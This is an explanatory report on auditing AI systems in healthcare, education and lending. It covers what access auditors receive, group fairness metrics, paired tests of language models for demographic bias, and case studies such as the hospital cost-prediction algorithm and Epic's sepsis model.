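# Why access to model code, datasets and documentation matters for auditing AI systems in health, education and finance

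## What is an audit of an AI system, and what can an auditor be given?

Hospitals, schools and banks use AI systems to help decide who gets extra medical care, what grade a student receives and who gets a loan. Most of these systems use a model, a program that learns from past cases to predict something about a new one, such as how ill a patient will become or whether a borrower will repay. The people affected usually see little beyond the decision. In an audit, someone else examines the system more closely. Researchers, journalists, regulators and paid firms all carry out audits, and their findings depend on what they can see. They may have access to the model's code, the data behind it, a file of past decisions, or only a screen that returns an answer.

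*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defines auditing as the systematic evaluation of a system, often against criteria fixed in advance. The criteria can come from a statute, an industry standard or the developer's claims about the product. *Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) notes that audits produce information, and it is then up to a court, a regulator or the public to act on it.

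### Who does the auditing

An external audit is an evaluation of a system against stated criteria by someone other than its developer or user. An internal audit is carried out by an organisation's own staff. Commissioned external auditors work under contract to the audited organisation, meaning the company or public body whose system is being examined, while independent external auditors have no such contract. Much of the literature calls internal, commissioned and independent audits first-, second- and third-party audits respectively.

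*Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field, gives examples of each. Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. The press reported the case in 2018, which is unusual because companies rarely publish their internal reviews. Two academics, Wilson and Mislove, worked as contractors for pymetrics, a firm that screens job candidates. They examined its code, tested it on deliberately biased data, and published the full method and results at a research conference. Critics objected when pymetrics marketed the study as a "third-party audit", because the company had paid for it and several employees were co-authors. HireVue, a competitor, also commissioned an audit, but required people to sign a non-disclosure agreement to read the report. The best-known independent case is from 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica analysed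 COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica found that the score wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants.

Auditors with more access to a system tend to have less freedom to publish what they find. In an interview for Marketplace's *Algorithms can be biased, could auditors lend a hand?*, Sasha Costanza-Chock, who co-wrote the survey, said that commissioned auditors almost always sign non-disclosure agreements, while independent auditors can publish but see the least. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) describe a similar pattern in which internal teams typically see everything inside the model, while outside researchers and civil society groups typically see inputs and outputs.

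Auditing terms are used inconsistently, and readers of audit reports should expect this. Cen and Alur use "external" only for auditors whom the organisation hires. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, note that some people call a paid consultant a "third party" even though the payment compromises the independence that the phrase suggests. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) reserves "audit" for work with formal access to the system and a definite outcome, such as pass or fail. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, also include access to non-public information in their definition, though they write only about the most capable general-purpose systems. The narrow usage has some merit, because a customer who hears that a product "passed an audit" will assume that the auditor was able to examine it properly. But it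 would also exclude ProPublica's work on COMPAS and many of the other findings that made people want audits.

### What the auditor can receive

Seven kinds of material come up again and again. The examples below imagine a hospital model that flags patients for extra care.

| Material | What it is | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Query access | The ability to submit inputs and read the outputs | Type in an invented patient's history and read the risk score |
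| Model parameters | The numbers inside the model that turn an input into an output | The weight that the model puts on a past diagnosis |
| Source code | The written instructions that prepare the data, train the model and turn its score into a decision | The line that flags every patient above a cut-off |
| Training data | The past cases from which the model learned | Several years of patient files |
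| Decision records | Case-by-case records of what the system received, what it produced and what happened afterwards | One patient's history, score and later illness |
| Evaluation protocol | The test cases, settings, scoring rules and code that produce a reported result | The patients and cut-off behind an advertised accuracy figure |
| Documentation | Written accounts of the system's purpose, design, data and limits, of which the shortest standard form is the model card | A page stating which patients the model suits |

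*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts access into levels. With black-box access, the auditor can only submit inputs and see outputs. Grey-box access adds limited information about the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible answer. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect all of the model's parameters and its internal calculations on any input, and can train it further to see what changes. The paper also describes "de facto" white-box access, in which the auditor can run any analysis through an interface but cannot copy the parameters, so a developer worried about theft might accept it.

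Outside-the-box access covers material around the model, such as source code, training data, documentation and the results of internal tests. It is separate from the levels of access to the model itself. An auditor who has every parameter of the hospital model still cannot read from them which patients were in the training data, or why the developer chose those patients. The amount of information that outside-the-box access provides also varies widely. Casper and colleagues point out that a model card conveys much less than full records of training and testing, though both count as this kind of access.

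Researchers also define these labels differently. Cen and Alur treat source code and the training procedure as part of white-box access, while Casper and colleagues class both as outside-the-box access. Decision records fit neither scheme well. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) class audits that use recorded inputs and outputs as black-box, which is right in the sense that the auditor never looks inside the model. But a decision record can also include what later happened to the person, which an auditor cannot learn by querying the model. An audit report is therefore much easier to interpret if it lists the items the auditor held.

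None of these items replaces the others. Cen and Alur explain that the same training data can produce many different models, depending on the settings and the learning method, and that the same training procedure can also produce different models. An auditor who has only the data or only the code can find warning signs but cannot establish how the finished system behaves. Access to the finished system does not reveal the developer's reasons, which matter wherever the law considers intent.

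### Three different faults

People use the word "bias" for at least three things, and an auditor needs different evidence for each.

One is a difference in errors or outcomes between groups. For example, the hospital model misses more sick patients in one group than in another, or a lender approves one group less often. Counting can reveal such a gap, but it can't by itself establish why the gap exists or that anyone broke the law.

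Unlawful discrimination is defined in terms of protected attributes, which are characteristics such as race or sex on which the law restricts unequal treatment. US lawyers distinguish two forms. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute, as when a credit model deducts points for being a woman. Disparate impact is disproportionate harm to a protected group from a rule that does not mention the group. For example, a lender that scores applicants by postcode may never record race, but where people of different races live in different places, postcode is a proxy for race, meaning that it stands in for it. An auditor might find evidence of disparate treatment in the source code or the list of inputs, but looking for disparate impact starts with comparing results across groups.

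A common US benchmark for disparate impact is the four-fifths rule, under which a group draws scrutiny if its selection rate falls below 80% of the most favoured group's rate. A ratio below that threshold does not settle the legal case, because the defendant can still try to show that the challenged selection rule serves a legitimate need. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) observes that most statutes turn disparate impact into a ratio of selection rates, but slightly overstates the similarity when it concludes that disparate impact is the statistical idea of equal selection rates "by another name".

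Whether a disparity counts as a legal violation can also change when the disparity itself does not. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator for consumer lending, published a rule that removes disparate impact from its regulation on equal credit. The rule took effect on July 21, according to a law firm's briefing, Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), which adds that courts may not accept the Bureau's reading of the statute. The old standard had been in place since 1977, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, from the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC). Berry (2026) reported in August, in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, that the Federal Trade Commission had also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims. A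 federal regulator might therefore have treated a lender's lopsided approvals as a violation in June but not the same approvals in August. On October 29 two civic groups, whose lawyers include the NCLC, sued over the Bureau's rule, according to Rouzer (2026), *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

The remaining fault is a mismatch between what the model's users care about and the target variable, the quantity that the model learns to predict. One US hospital care algorithm, for example, predicted what patients would cost when the aim was to find those who most needed help. In an example from Cen and Alur, one of the formulas that Facebook used to rank posts around 2017 gave an emoji reaction five times the weight of a "like". The company's own data scientists found that posts drawing the angry emoji were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation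 and low-quality material. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and a whistleblower made it public in 2021. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have made the company justify the formula or drop it.

A model with this fault can be extremely accurate, and equally accurate for every group. To find the fault, an auditor has to learn what the model predicts, usually from code or documentation, and compare that with what the organisation says the system is for. One fault can also cause another. A badly chosen target may produce unequal outcomes, which may in turn amount to disparate impact.

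### Counting errors in two groups

A group metric is a number that compares a system's decisions or errors between two groups of people. Suppose the hospital model assesses 1,000 patients in group A and 1,000 in group B, and that 300 patients in each group truly need extra care. Three rates describe what happens within each group:

- Selection rate = patients flagged ÷ all patients
- True positive rate = patients in need whom the model flags ÷ all patients in need
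- False positive rate = patients not in need whom the model flags ÷ all patients not in need

| | Group A | Group B | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1,000 | 1,000 | Each patient's group, from the decision records |
| In need | 300 | 300 | Group and later outcome, from the decision records, plus a definition of need, from the documentation |
| In need, flagged | 240 | 180 | Group, flag and outcome for the same patient, or totals from the hospital |
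| In need, not flagged | 60 | 120 | The same |
| Not in need, flagged | 70 | 70 | The same |
| Not in need, not flagged | 630 | 630 | The same |
| Selection rate | 0.31 | 0.25 | Group and flag only |
| True positive rate | 0.80 | 0.60 | Group, flag and outcome |
| False positive rate | 0.10 | 0.10 | Group, flag and outcome |

*AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018), which describes an open-source toolkit from IBM, subtracts the advantaged group's rate from the disadvantaged group's, so zero means parity. The statistical parity difference is the gap in selection rates, here 0.25 − 0.31 = −0.06. The average odds difference is the mean of the gaps in true and false positive rates. Here those gaps are 0.60 − 0.80 = −0.20 and 0.10 − 0.10 = 0, so the mean is −0.10. The negative values mean that group B does worse, because patients flagged in this hospital get help. The auditor has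 to decide which outcome counts as favourable before interpreting the sign, since being flagged is harmful in some settings, such as a courtroom.

The choice of metric affects what an audit finds. The ratio of selection rates is 0.25 ÷ 0.31, or about 0.81, which just passes the four-fifths rule. An auditor who knew only which patients were flagged would therefore report a modest gap. Yet the model misses 120 patients in need in group B and 60 in group A. The hospital could close the selection gap by flagging another 60 patients in group B who need nothing, and it would still miss the same 120. The average odds difference can also hide disparities, because its two parts can cancel, so a careful report gives the two gaps separately. If the model wrongly flagged 210 patients in group B, for example, the false positive gap would be +0.20 and the average would be zero, although group B would be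 worse served on both counts.

An auditor can also check whether a model is calibrated across groups, meaning that patients with the same score are in need at the same rate whichever group they belong to. A full test requires the scores, but an auditor with only the flags can do a rough one. Among flagged patients, 77% in group A and 72% in group B are in need. Among unflagged patients, 9% in group A and 16% in group B are in need, so an unflagged patient in group B is nearly twice as likely to be in need as one in group A.

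The dispute over COMPAS was about this choice. ProPublica compared false positive rates and found a racial disparity; the developer, Northpointe, replied that the scores were calibrated. Vadlamani and colleagues use the case to show that analysts can reach conflicting conclusions from the same data when nobody has set the criterion beforehand. More data would not necessarily have settled the dispute. If only 150 patients in group B were in need, and the model kept group A's rates of 0.80 and 0.10 for both groups, it would flag 120 patients in group B correctly and 85 wrongly. Only 59% of its flags in group B would then be correct, compared with 77% in group A. When need differs between groups and prediction is imperfect, equal error rates and calibration cannot both hold.

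An auditor cannot fill the table with query access alone. They can submit real patients' histories and count the flags, but neither the model's outputs nor its parameters and source code show who later fell ill. Totals from the organisation can be enough, if it reports them honestly. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined an algorithm that a tax authority used to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Zaccour and colleagues report that the Institute had only the counts of right and wrong decisions by gender, with no input data and no way to query the model. Those counts still served in legal proceedings as evidence of indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact.

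The row for group membership is often the hardest to fill in, because many organisations do not record race. Guessing it is risky, and New York City's rules for audits of hiring software forbid it. According to Cen and Alur, a job applicant who does not state a race or sex is left out of that part of the count. The row for need has a less visible problem, because somebody has to decide what "in need" means. If the hospital's records measure need by past spending, an auditor could fill in every cell correctly, find no gap between the groups, and miss that the model was predicting the wrong thing.

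## What can be found by testing a system only from outside?

An auditor who can only query a system can still choose its inputs, which someone working from past records cannot do. The auditor can therefore run an experiment by changing one detail about an applicant, keeping everything else the same, and seeing whether the answer changes. However, query access alone does not let the auditor count the system's errors.

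### How a paired test works

Researchers call this experiment a paired or counterfactual test. It goes like this:

1. Write a case, or take a real one, with everything the system needs to give an answer.
2. Copy it and change only a name or a demographic detail, such as the patient's race.
3. Submit the two versions separately, so that the first answer cannot influence the second.
4. Record whether the answers differ, and in which direction.
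5. Repeat with many other cases.

A single changed answer is weak evidence that the name had an effect. Most recent studies test large language models, the text-generating programs behind products such as ChatGPT. These usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get two different answers. Random changes go in both directions about equally often, so they tend to cancel out over many pairs, while a real effect of the name does not.

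Choosing what to compare a system's answers against is difficult. Saravi, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models*, gave three commercial models 705 dental X-rays with different patient labels. Of their two control versions, one left out the fields for race and sex, and the other filled them in with "Not stated". For some models, the words "Not stated" changed the answers, so auditors should report exactly what their control version contained.

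### Telling a gap from chance

Suppose an auditor submits 500 loan applications under white-sounding names and 500 different applications under Black-sounding names. The system approves 60% of the first set and 55% of the second. Another 1,000 applications would give a somewhat different gap, and the standard error measures how much the gap tends to vary:

standard error = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

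Here p₁ and p₂ are the two approval rates, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applications. The standard error is √(0.60 × 0.40/500 + 0.55 × 0.45/500) = 0.0312. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the 95% margin of error, 6.1 percentage points. The gap is 5 points, plus or minus 6.1, so the auditor cannot rule out that the system treats both groups alike.

Now suppose the auditor submits 500 applications twice each, once under each kind of name, and gets the same two approval rates:

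| | Approved under the Black-sounding name | Refused under the Black-sounding name |
|---|---|---|
| Approved under the white-sounding name | 260 | 40 |
| Refused under the white-sounding name | 15 | 185 |

The gap is (40 − 15)/500, which is again 5 points. The standard error now depends on the pairs that differ. If b pairs differ one way, c differ the other way, and n is the number of pairs, then:

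standard error = √( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

This gives √(55 − 1.25)/500 = 0.0147 and a margin of about 2.9 points. The plausible range is 2.1 to 7.9 points, which excludes zero.

Pairing helps because it puts the same applicants in both groups. Applicants differ in income, debts and much else, so without pairing, one group may by chance have weaker applicants, which would look just like discrimination. The auditor would also need about 2,270 applications per group to get a margin of error of 2.9 points without pairing.

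The usual significance test for paired answers, McNemar's test, uses only the 55 pairs that differ. If the name made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 40 to 15 would occur about once in a thousand times.

### Medical advice

In a test of this kind published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025, a team led by Mahmud Omar gave nine language models 1,000 emergency-department cases, each with 32 patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. According to *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, an announcement from the team's own institution, Mount Sinai, the models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients described as high-income and more often advised no further testing for low-income patients with the same symptoms.

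UCSF's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that the models were much more likely to send patients labelled Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental-health assessments. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that recommendations for mental-health assessment were about six to seven times as frequent for patients labelled LGBTQIA+.

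The problem persists in newer models. Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) ran 500 cases through GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?* and found no improvement over the older GPT-4o. GPT-5 recommended mental-health screening in every case that carried certain LGBTQIA+ labels, whereas GPT-4o did so in 41–73% of cases for comparable groups.

*Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* applied the same benchmark to OpenEvidence, a product that tens of thousands of US doctors use every day. Across 100 cases and 20 labels, OpenEvidence's advice on triage, tests and treatment stayed consistent, but it recommended mental-health screening in 78–87% of responses for patients labelled unhoused, compared with 9% when the case carried no label.

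A small sample can leave open whether a system is biased, as in a test of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched for consumers in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 cases and submitted each in 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and sex, among other things. The product recommended care that was not urgent enough for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of white patients. The difference is 2.7 points, but the data are compatible with anything from about −8 to +14. The researchers acknowledge this uncertainty in the abstract, yet in the discussion they describe the product as "showing resistance to sociodemographic biases". That claim goes too far, because the test could not rule out a gap of 14 points, which would be serious.

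In very large samples, by contrast, even tiny differences can be statistically significant. Saravi and colleagues collected 25,380 answers about their X-rays and found statistically significant effects of race in all three models. But every shift on their rating scales was less than 6% of the step between adjacent categories, such as a filling and a root canal. The models also disagreed about the diagnosis so often that the choice of model affected the answer more than any demographic label did. Because nobody checked the recommendations against a correct answer, Saravi and colleagues describe their result as sensitivity to labels rather than clinical bias.

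### Grading and teacher tools

Common Sense Media (2025), a US non-profit, assessed four AI teacher assistants, which draft lesson plans, feedback and paperwork. Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025) describes the assessment's paired test. The researchers asked tools from Google and MagicSchool for a plan to help a student who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively. They submitted the request 50 times with white-coded names and 50 times with Black-coded names.

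The behaviour plans for Black-coded names were more punitive on the whole, but many looked fine in isolation, so a teacher reading one plan at a time would probably not notice the difference. Both companies said they could not replicate the finding, but Google switched off the shortcut that prompted teachers to generate such plans while it did more testing. Common Sense Media's *AI Teacher Assistants*, an online summary of the assessment, advises schools not to use AI for behaviour plans but gives no effect size. The test also used only one student's story, so it cannot show whether the tools would treat a quiet student who skips class the same way.

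Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, used far more varied material, 600 real essays by eighth-graders. They asked four models, including GPT-4o, for feedback that would help the student revise. In each version they added a sentence about the student, such as "The student is Black / African American." They then found the 20 words most typical of the feedback under each label and measured how much of the feedback those words made up.

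When the prompt identified the student as an English language learner, the share of words typical of that label, such as "spelling", "tense" and "mistake", rose from 4.9% to about 8.7%. When the prompt identified the student as Black, the share of words typical of that label rose from 1.0% to about 2.9%, with "powerful" and "diverse" appearing more often and "evidence" and "unclear" less often. Some increase was inevitable because the researchers had picked words that differed between versions. The words themselves are more informative than the size of the increase, since they suggest that some students got praise where others got useful criticism.

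In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) tested whether writing style affects the grades that language models give. They wrote model answers to 60 questions and rewrote each answer with grammar errors, in informal language, and in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. They then told two open models, LLaMA 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, to ignore style and grade every version out of 10.

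| Average points lost by essays | LLaMA | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Answers in mathematics and programming lost almost nothing. Only 20 of the questions called for essays, but pairing still made the penalties clear. But the result depends on the rewritten essays being as well argued as the originals, which is harder to guarantee for an essay than for an equation.

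An auditor who submits the same essay under two names would miss a penalty against non-native speakers, because the writing is the same in both versions. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) reports that GPT-4o could often tell from an essay alone whether the writer was a native speaker. When it guessed, it was right about 75–87% of the time.

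### Mortgage applications

In an early lending test, Bowen and colleagues built 6,000 experimental applications from 1,000 real ones, stating each applicant's race outright, and found racial disparities in GPT-4 Turbo's decisions. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes that study and also tests whether a neighbourhood can act as a proxy for race.

The researchers started with real loan applications that lenders had refused, from US neighbourhoods with large Black, Hispanic or Asian populations. They copied each application and replaced the neighbourhood's minority share and relative income with those of a mostly white neighbourhood of similar income in the same metropolitan area. They submitted the resulting 8,373 pairs, from five states, to four small open models.

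Three of the four models refused the minority-neighbourhood version more often. The average gap was 12.0 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B, 8.8 for a version of Llama adapted to finance, and 4.1 for Qwen2.5-7B. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the copies.

The fourth model, Mistral-7B, had an average gap of only 0.6 points, so an auditor who counted only approvals would have passed it. But the researchers had also asked each model to give its reasons from a standard list. The list included "Other", which gives a refused applicant nothing to correct or dispute. When Mistral refused both versions of an application from a Hispanic neighbourhood in New York, it gave "Other" as a reason for 51.3% of the originals and 7.7% of the copies.

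These gaps are probably larger than they would be at a bank. The public records contain no credit scores, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have relied more on the neighbourhood because they had so little other information. A lender also has no obvious reason to give an underwriting model the minority share of a neighbourhood's population. But the study shows that these models respond to that figure when given it, so a lender has good reason to check what its own system receives.

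### Where outside testing falls short

Invented cases may not resemble those of the people who use a system. Ramaswamy and colleagues also compared ChatGPT Health's advice with three physicians' judgement, and found that it failed to send 52% of emergencies to the emergency department. That figure comes from only two conditions, a severe asthma attack and a complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In a supplementary test with four textbook emergencies, such as stroke, the product made no such error in 128 responses. The failures are real, but a different choice of cases would change the 52%. *AI Triage in Primary Care* adds that written cases leave out much of clinical practice, including patients who describe symptoms in their own words and doctors who override the system.

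Test results also depend on how the auditor signals group membership. Tan and colleagues repeated their test with names alone, such as Lakisha or Emily, and found smaller and less consistent effects than with explicit labels. In *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), a small experiment with four documents, models gave identical text different scores depending on the name in the file's title. The effect also changed when a model opened the file through a tool instead of receiving the text in the prompt. Some of the effect cancelled out in the averages. For one model, replacing a Russian first name with a Chinese surname raised one document's score by 0.24 and lowered another's by 0.35.

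A finished product also contains more than a model, because the company that builds it usually adds hidden instructions that can change the results. When Agarwal and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to ignore neighbourhood characteristics, its average gap fell from 12.0 points to 5.6, but when they told it to act as a fair-lending examiner, the gap rose to 14.1. A test of the model alone therefore cannot show whether a lender that adds its own instructions is lending fairly. As Vadlamani and colleagues point out, deployed systems often combine several models with other software, so even adding the right instructions would not recreate the whole product.

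Companies can change a product without announcing it, so an old result may not apply to the new version. Saravi and colleagues dealt with this by making all their queries within four days and logging the exact model version each time. Without such records, disagreements are hard to resolve. When Google and MagicSchool failed to replicate Common Sense Media's finding, they might have tested a newer version, worded the request differently, or received different answers by chance. An auditor can check for version changes by resubmitting a fixed set of cases every few weeks. A sudden shift in the answers suggests that something has changed, though it does not show what.

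A well-run paired test shows that the altered detail changed the answer, but not why. The cause could lie in the training data, later fine-tuning or a hidden instruction, and each would need a different remedy. For example, the finance-adapted Llama gave credit history as a reason for refusal more often in minority neighbourhoods, although the applications contained no credit information. Agarwal and colleagues documented this pattern but could not use their test to trace it to anything in the model's training.

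Paired tests are well suited to finding disparate treatment, but they can miss the disparate impact of a rule such as scoring applicants by postcode. Changing the applicant's name would not change the score, so the test would show no gap, however badly the rule harmed one group. The auditor could vary the postcode instead, but would still need to know who applies from each area to work out the harm. Paired tests would also miss a model that predicts the wrong thing for everyone.

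All of these tests also depend on being able to submit cases, which outsiders cannot do for many of the systems that decide who gets care or credit. Anyone can put questions to a chatbot, but a hospital's risk score typically runs inside its records system, and a bank's underwriting model is reached through a real loan application. Agarwal and colleagues tested open models partly because they had no access to the proprietary systems that lenders are more likely to use.

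## How do decision records show that a health system predicts the wrong thing?

Decision records include what later happened to each patient, so an auditor can check whether the people a system ranks highest are the people it is supposed to find. The best-known check of this kind concerned a commercial algorithm that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. This happened because the algorithm predicted the cost of patients' care, while hospitals were trying to identify patients' need for care.

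### What the researchers were given

The algorithm chose patients for care management programmes, which provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments to people with complex illnesses. Because these programmes are expensive, hospitals reserve them for the patients with the highest predicted risk. In the hospital system the researchers studied, patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. For other patients above the 55th percentile, the hospital system asked the patient's doctor to consider whether the programme would help.

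The records came from a large academic hospital, so the study did not depend on the manufacturer's cooperation. They covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients between 2013 and 2015, with race as the patients themselves had reported it. For each patient and year, the researchers had three things:

- the inputs, which were the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, drugs and bills, but not race
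- the score
- what happened next, including costs, new diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure

Obermeyer and colleagues also knew what the developers had trained the algorithm to predict. They call this combination of information a rare opportunity because researchers usually lack at least one part of it.

### Equal scores, unequal illness

An auditor who only counted selections would have seen no harm to Black patients, because the algorithm selected them about 1.6 times as often as white patients. They made up about 12% of the records but 17.7% of the patients above the automatic cut-off. However, Black patients were also sicker, with an average of 1.9 chronic illnesses compared with 1.2 for white patients, so the auditor would also have needed to check whether they were selected often enough given how sick they were.

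To answer it, the researchers compared the health of Black and white patients with the same score. This is a calibration check with illness as the outcome. If R is the score and H is the number of active chronic illnesses in the year that the score covers, an unbiased algorithm should satisfy:

average H at score R among Black patients = average H at score R among white patients

The algorithm failed this check because Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26% more than the average of 3.8 for white patients. A count of diagnoses can mislead because people who rarely see a doctor have fewer illnesses on file, so the researchers also looked at test results. They found that Black patients had more severe diabetes and higher blood pressure than white patients with the same score.

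They then estimated how many places the gap had cost Black patients, using a simulation:

1. Take a white patient just above the cut-off and a Black patient just below it.
2. If the Black patient has more chronic illnesses, swap them.
3. Repeat until the patients on either side of the cut-off are equally ill.

The simulated swaps raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5% at the automatic cut-off, and also raised it at every other cut-off above the 50th percentile. The 46.5% measures the disparity. A hospital should not expect a better model to reach it, because the simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which a model has to predict.

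### Right about cost, wrong about need

When the researchers repeated the calibration check with cost in place of illness, the racial gap almost disappeared. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have about the same healthcare costs.

Both results can be true because spending depends on both how ill people are and how much care they manage to get. Black patients in the records had 58% more chronic illnesses than white patients, but their care cost only 12% more, $8,442 a year compared with $7,540. They made fewer outpatient visits and nearly twice as many emergency visits. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this to unequal access to care, and suggest that poverty, transport and distrust of doctors may be among the reasons.

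Suppose that a white patient with four chronic illnesses and a Black patient with five will each cost $8,000 next year. A perfect cost model gives them the same score even though the Black patient has more illnesses, so the disparity comes from choosing cost as the target. More training data or a better learning method would only bring both scores closer to $8,000. Removing race from the inputs, which the manufacturer had already done, does not help either.

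Cost was an understandable choice of what to predict. Every insured patient has bills in a standard format, while hospital databases don't record need directly. Care management programmes are also partly meant to save money. Many organisations, including schools that try to predict which students will drop out, face the same difficulty because what they care about is harder to record than something closely related to it.

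### Changing the target

If the target was the problem, a different target should reduce it. The researchers tested this by training three new models on the same patients and the same inputs. Only the target changed:

| What the model predicted | Black share of the top 3% of scores |
|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergency visits and hospital stays | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 26.7% |

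The Black share nearly doubled between the first model and the last. The middle row also weakens the financial argument for predicting total cost. A programme that keeps people out of hospital saves money only on care it can prevent, so even a hospital that wanted only to save money would have a reason to predict avoidable cost instead.

Chronic illness is still an imperfect target because it is a proxy for need and is measured from diagnoses, which have gaps. The sickest patients are also not necessarily those whom a nurse can help most. Hospitals assume they are, as Obermeyer and colleagues point out. Testing that assumption would take a separate study comparing similar patients with and without the programme.

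The researchers took their findings to the manufacturer. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the company confirmed the bias in a national data set of more than 3.5 million patients, so the bias was not limited to one hospital. The company then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted cost with predicted chronic illness, which reduced the bias by about 85% on one measure. That figure comes from a test on existing data, so it does not show how many hospitals adopted the change or whether their patients got better care.

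### What each record contributed

The study needed every kind of record that the hospital supplied:

| Record | What the researchers did with it | What would have happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| Each patient's race | Compared the two groups | They could not have looked for a racial gap |
| The scores | Compared patients whom the algorithm rated as equal | They would have known that Black patients were sicker, but not that the algorithm underrated them |
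| Diagnoses and test results | Measured illness separately from spending | They would have had only the cost check, which the algorithm passed |
| Later costs | Checked that the scores tracked spending equally well in both groups | They would have found the gap, with less evidence about its cause |
| The inputs | Trained new models on other targets | They could not have tested whether a different target would help |
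| The target variable | Linked the gap to a decision by the developer | They would have had to infer the target from how closely scores followed costs |

None of this required access to the model's parameters. An insurer with claims but no laboratory results would have had weaker evidence for the third row, because a diagnosis appears on a bill only if the patient has seen a doctor.

### A sepsis warning that missed most sepsis

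Outcome records can also show that a system performs badly for patients in general. Epic, whose records software runs in many US hospitals, supplied a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it with little independent evidence about its accuracy. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system from 2018 and 2019.

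Wong and colleagues first measured discrimination, here meaning how well a model separates patients who develop a condition from those who do not. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic's documents gave figures between 0.76 and 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63.

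They also counted what staff would have experienced with the alarm set at a score of 6:

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 |

The model flagged 843 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays, and only 12% of those alerts were correct, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Doctors had already noticed many of the cases it flagged. Alerts are most useful for patients who have not received antibiotics promptly, and only 183 of the sepsis patients the model flagged were in that group.

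This last count is possible only because the hospital's records give the time of each event. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) tested the model on about 77,000 stays. Its AUC was 0.62 for scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and fell to roughly chance when scores from after doctors had begun treatment were also removed. Much of the model's apparent skill seems to have come from signs that a doctor already suspected an infection. This resembles the fault in the care management algorithm, since a hospital wants warning of sepsis and the scores partly reflected what its own staff had already done.

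Performance also varied between hospitals. *Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance of a Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Lyons et al., 2023) found AUCs between 0.55 and 0.73 across nine hospitals in one network. In October 2022 the health-news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company changed its definition of when sepsis begins, made the model rely less on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. The three studies describe the original version, so they are a poor guide to the current one. Each hospital that trains the new model also needs to test how well it performs on local patients.

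### Medicare's AI-assisted approvals

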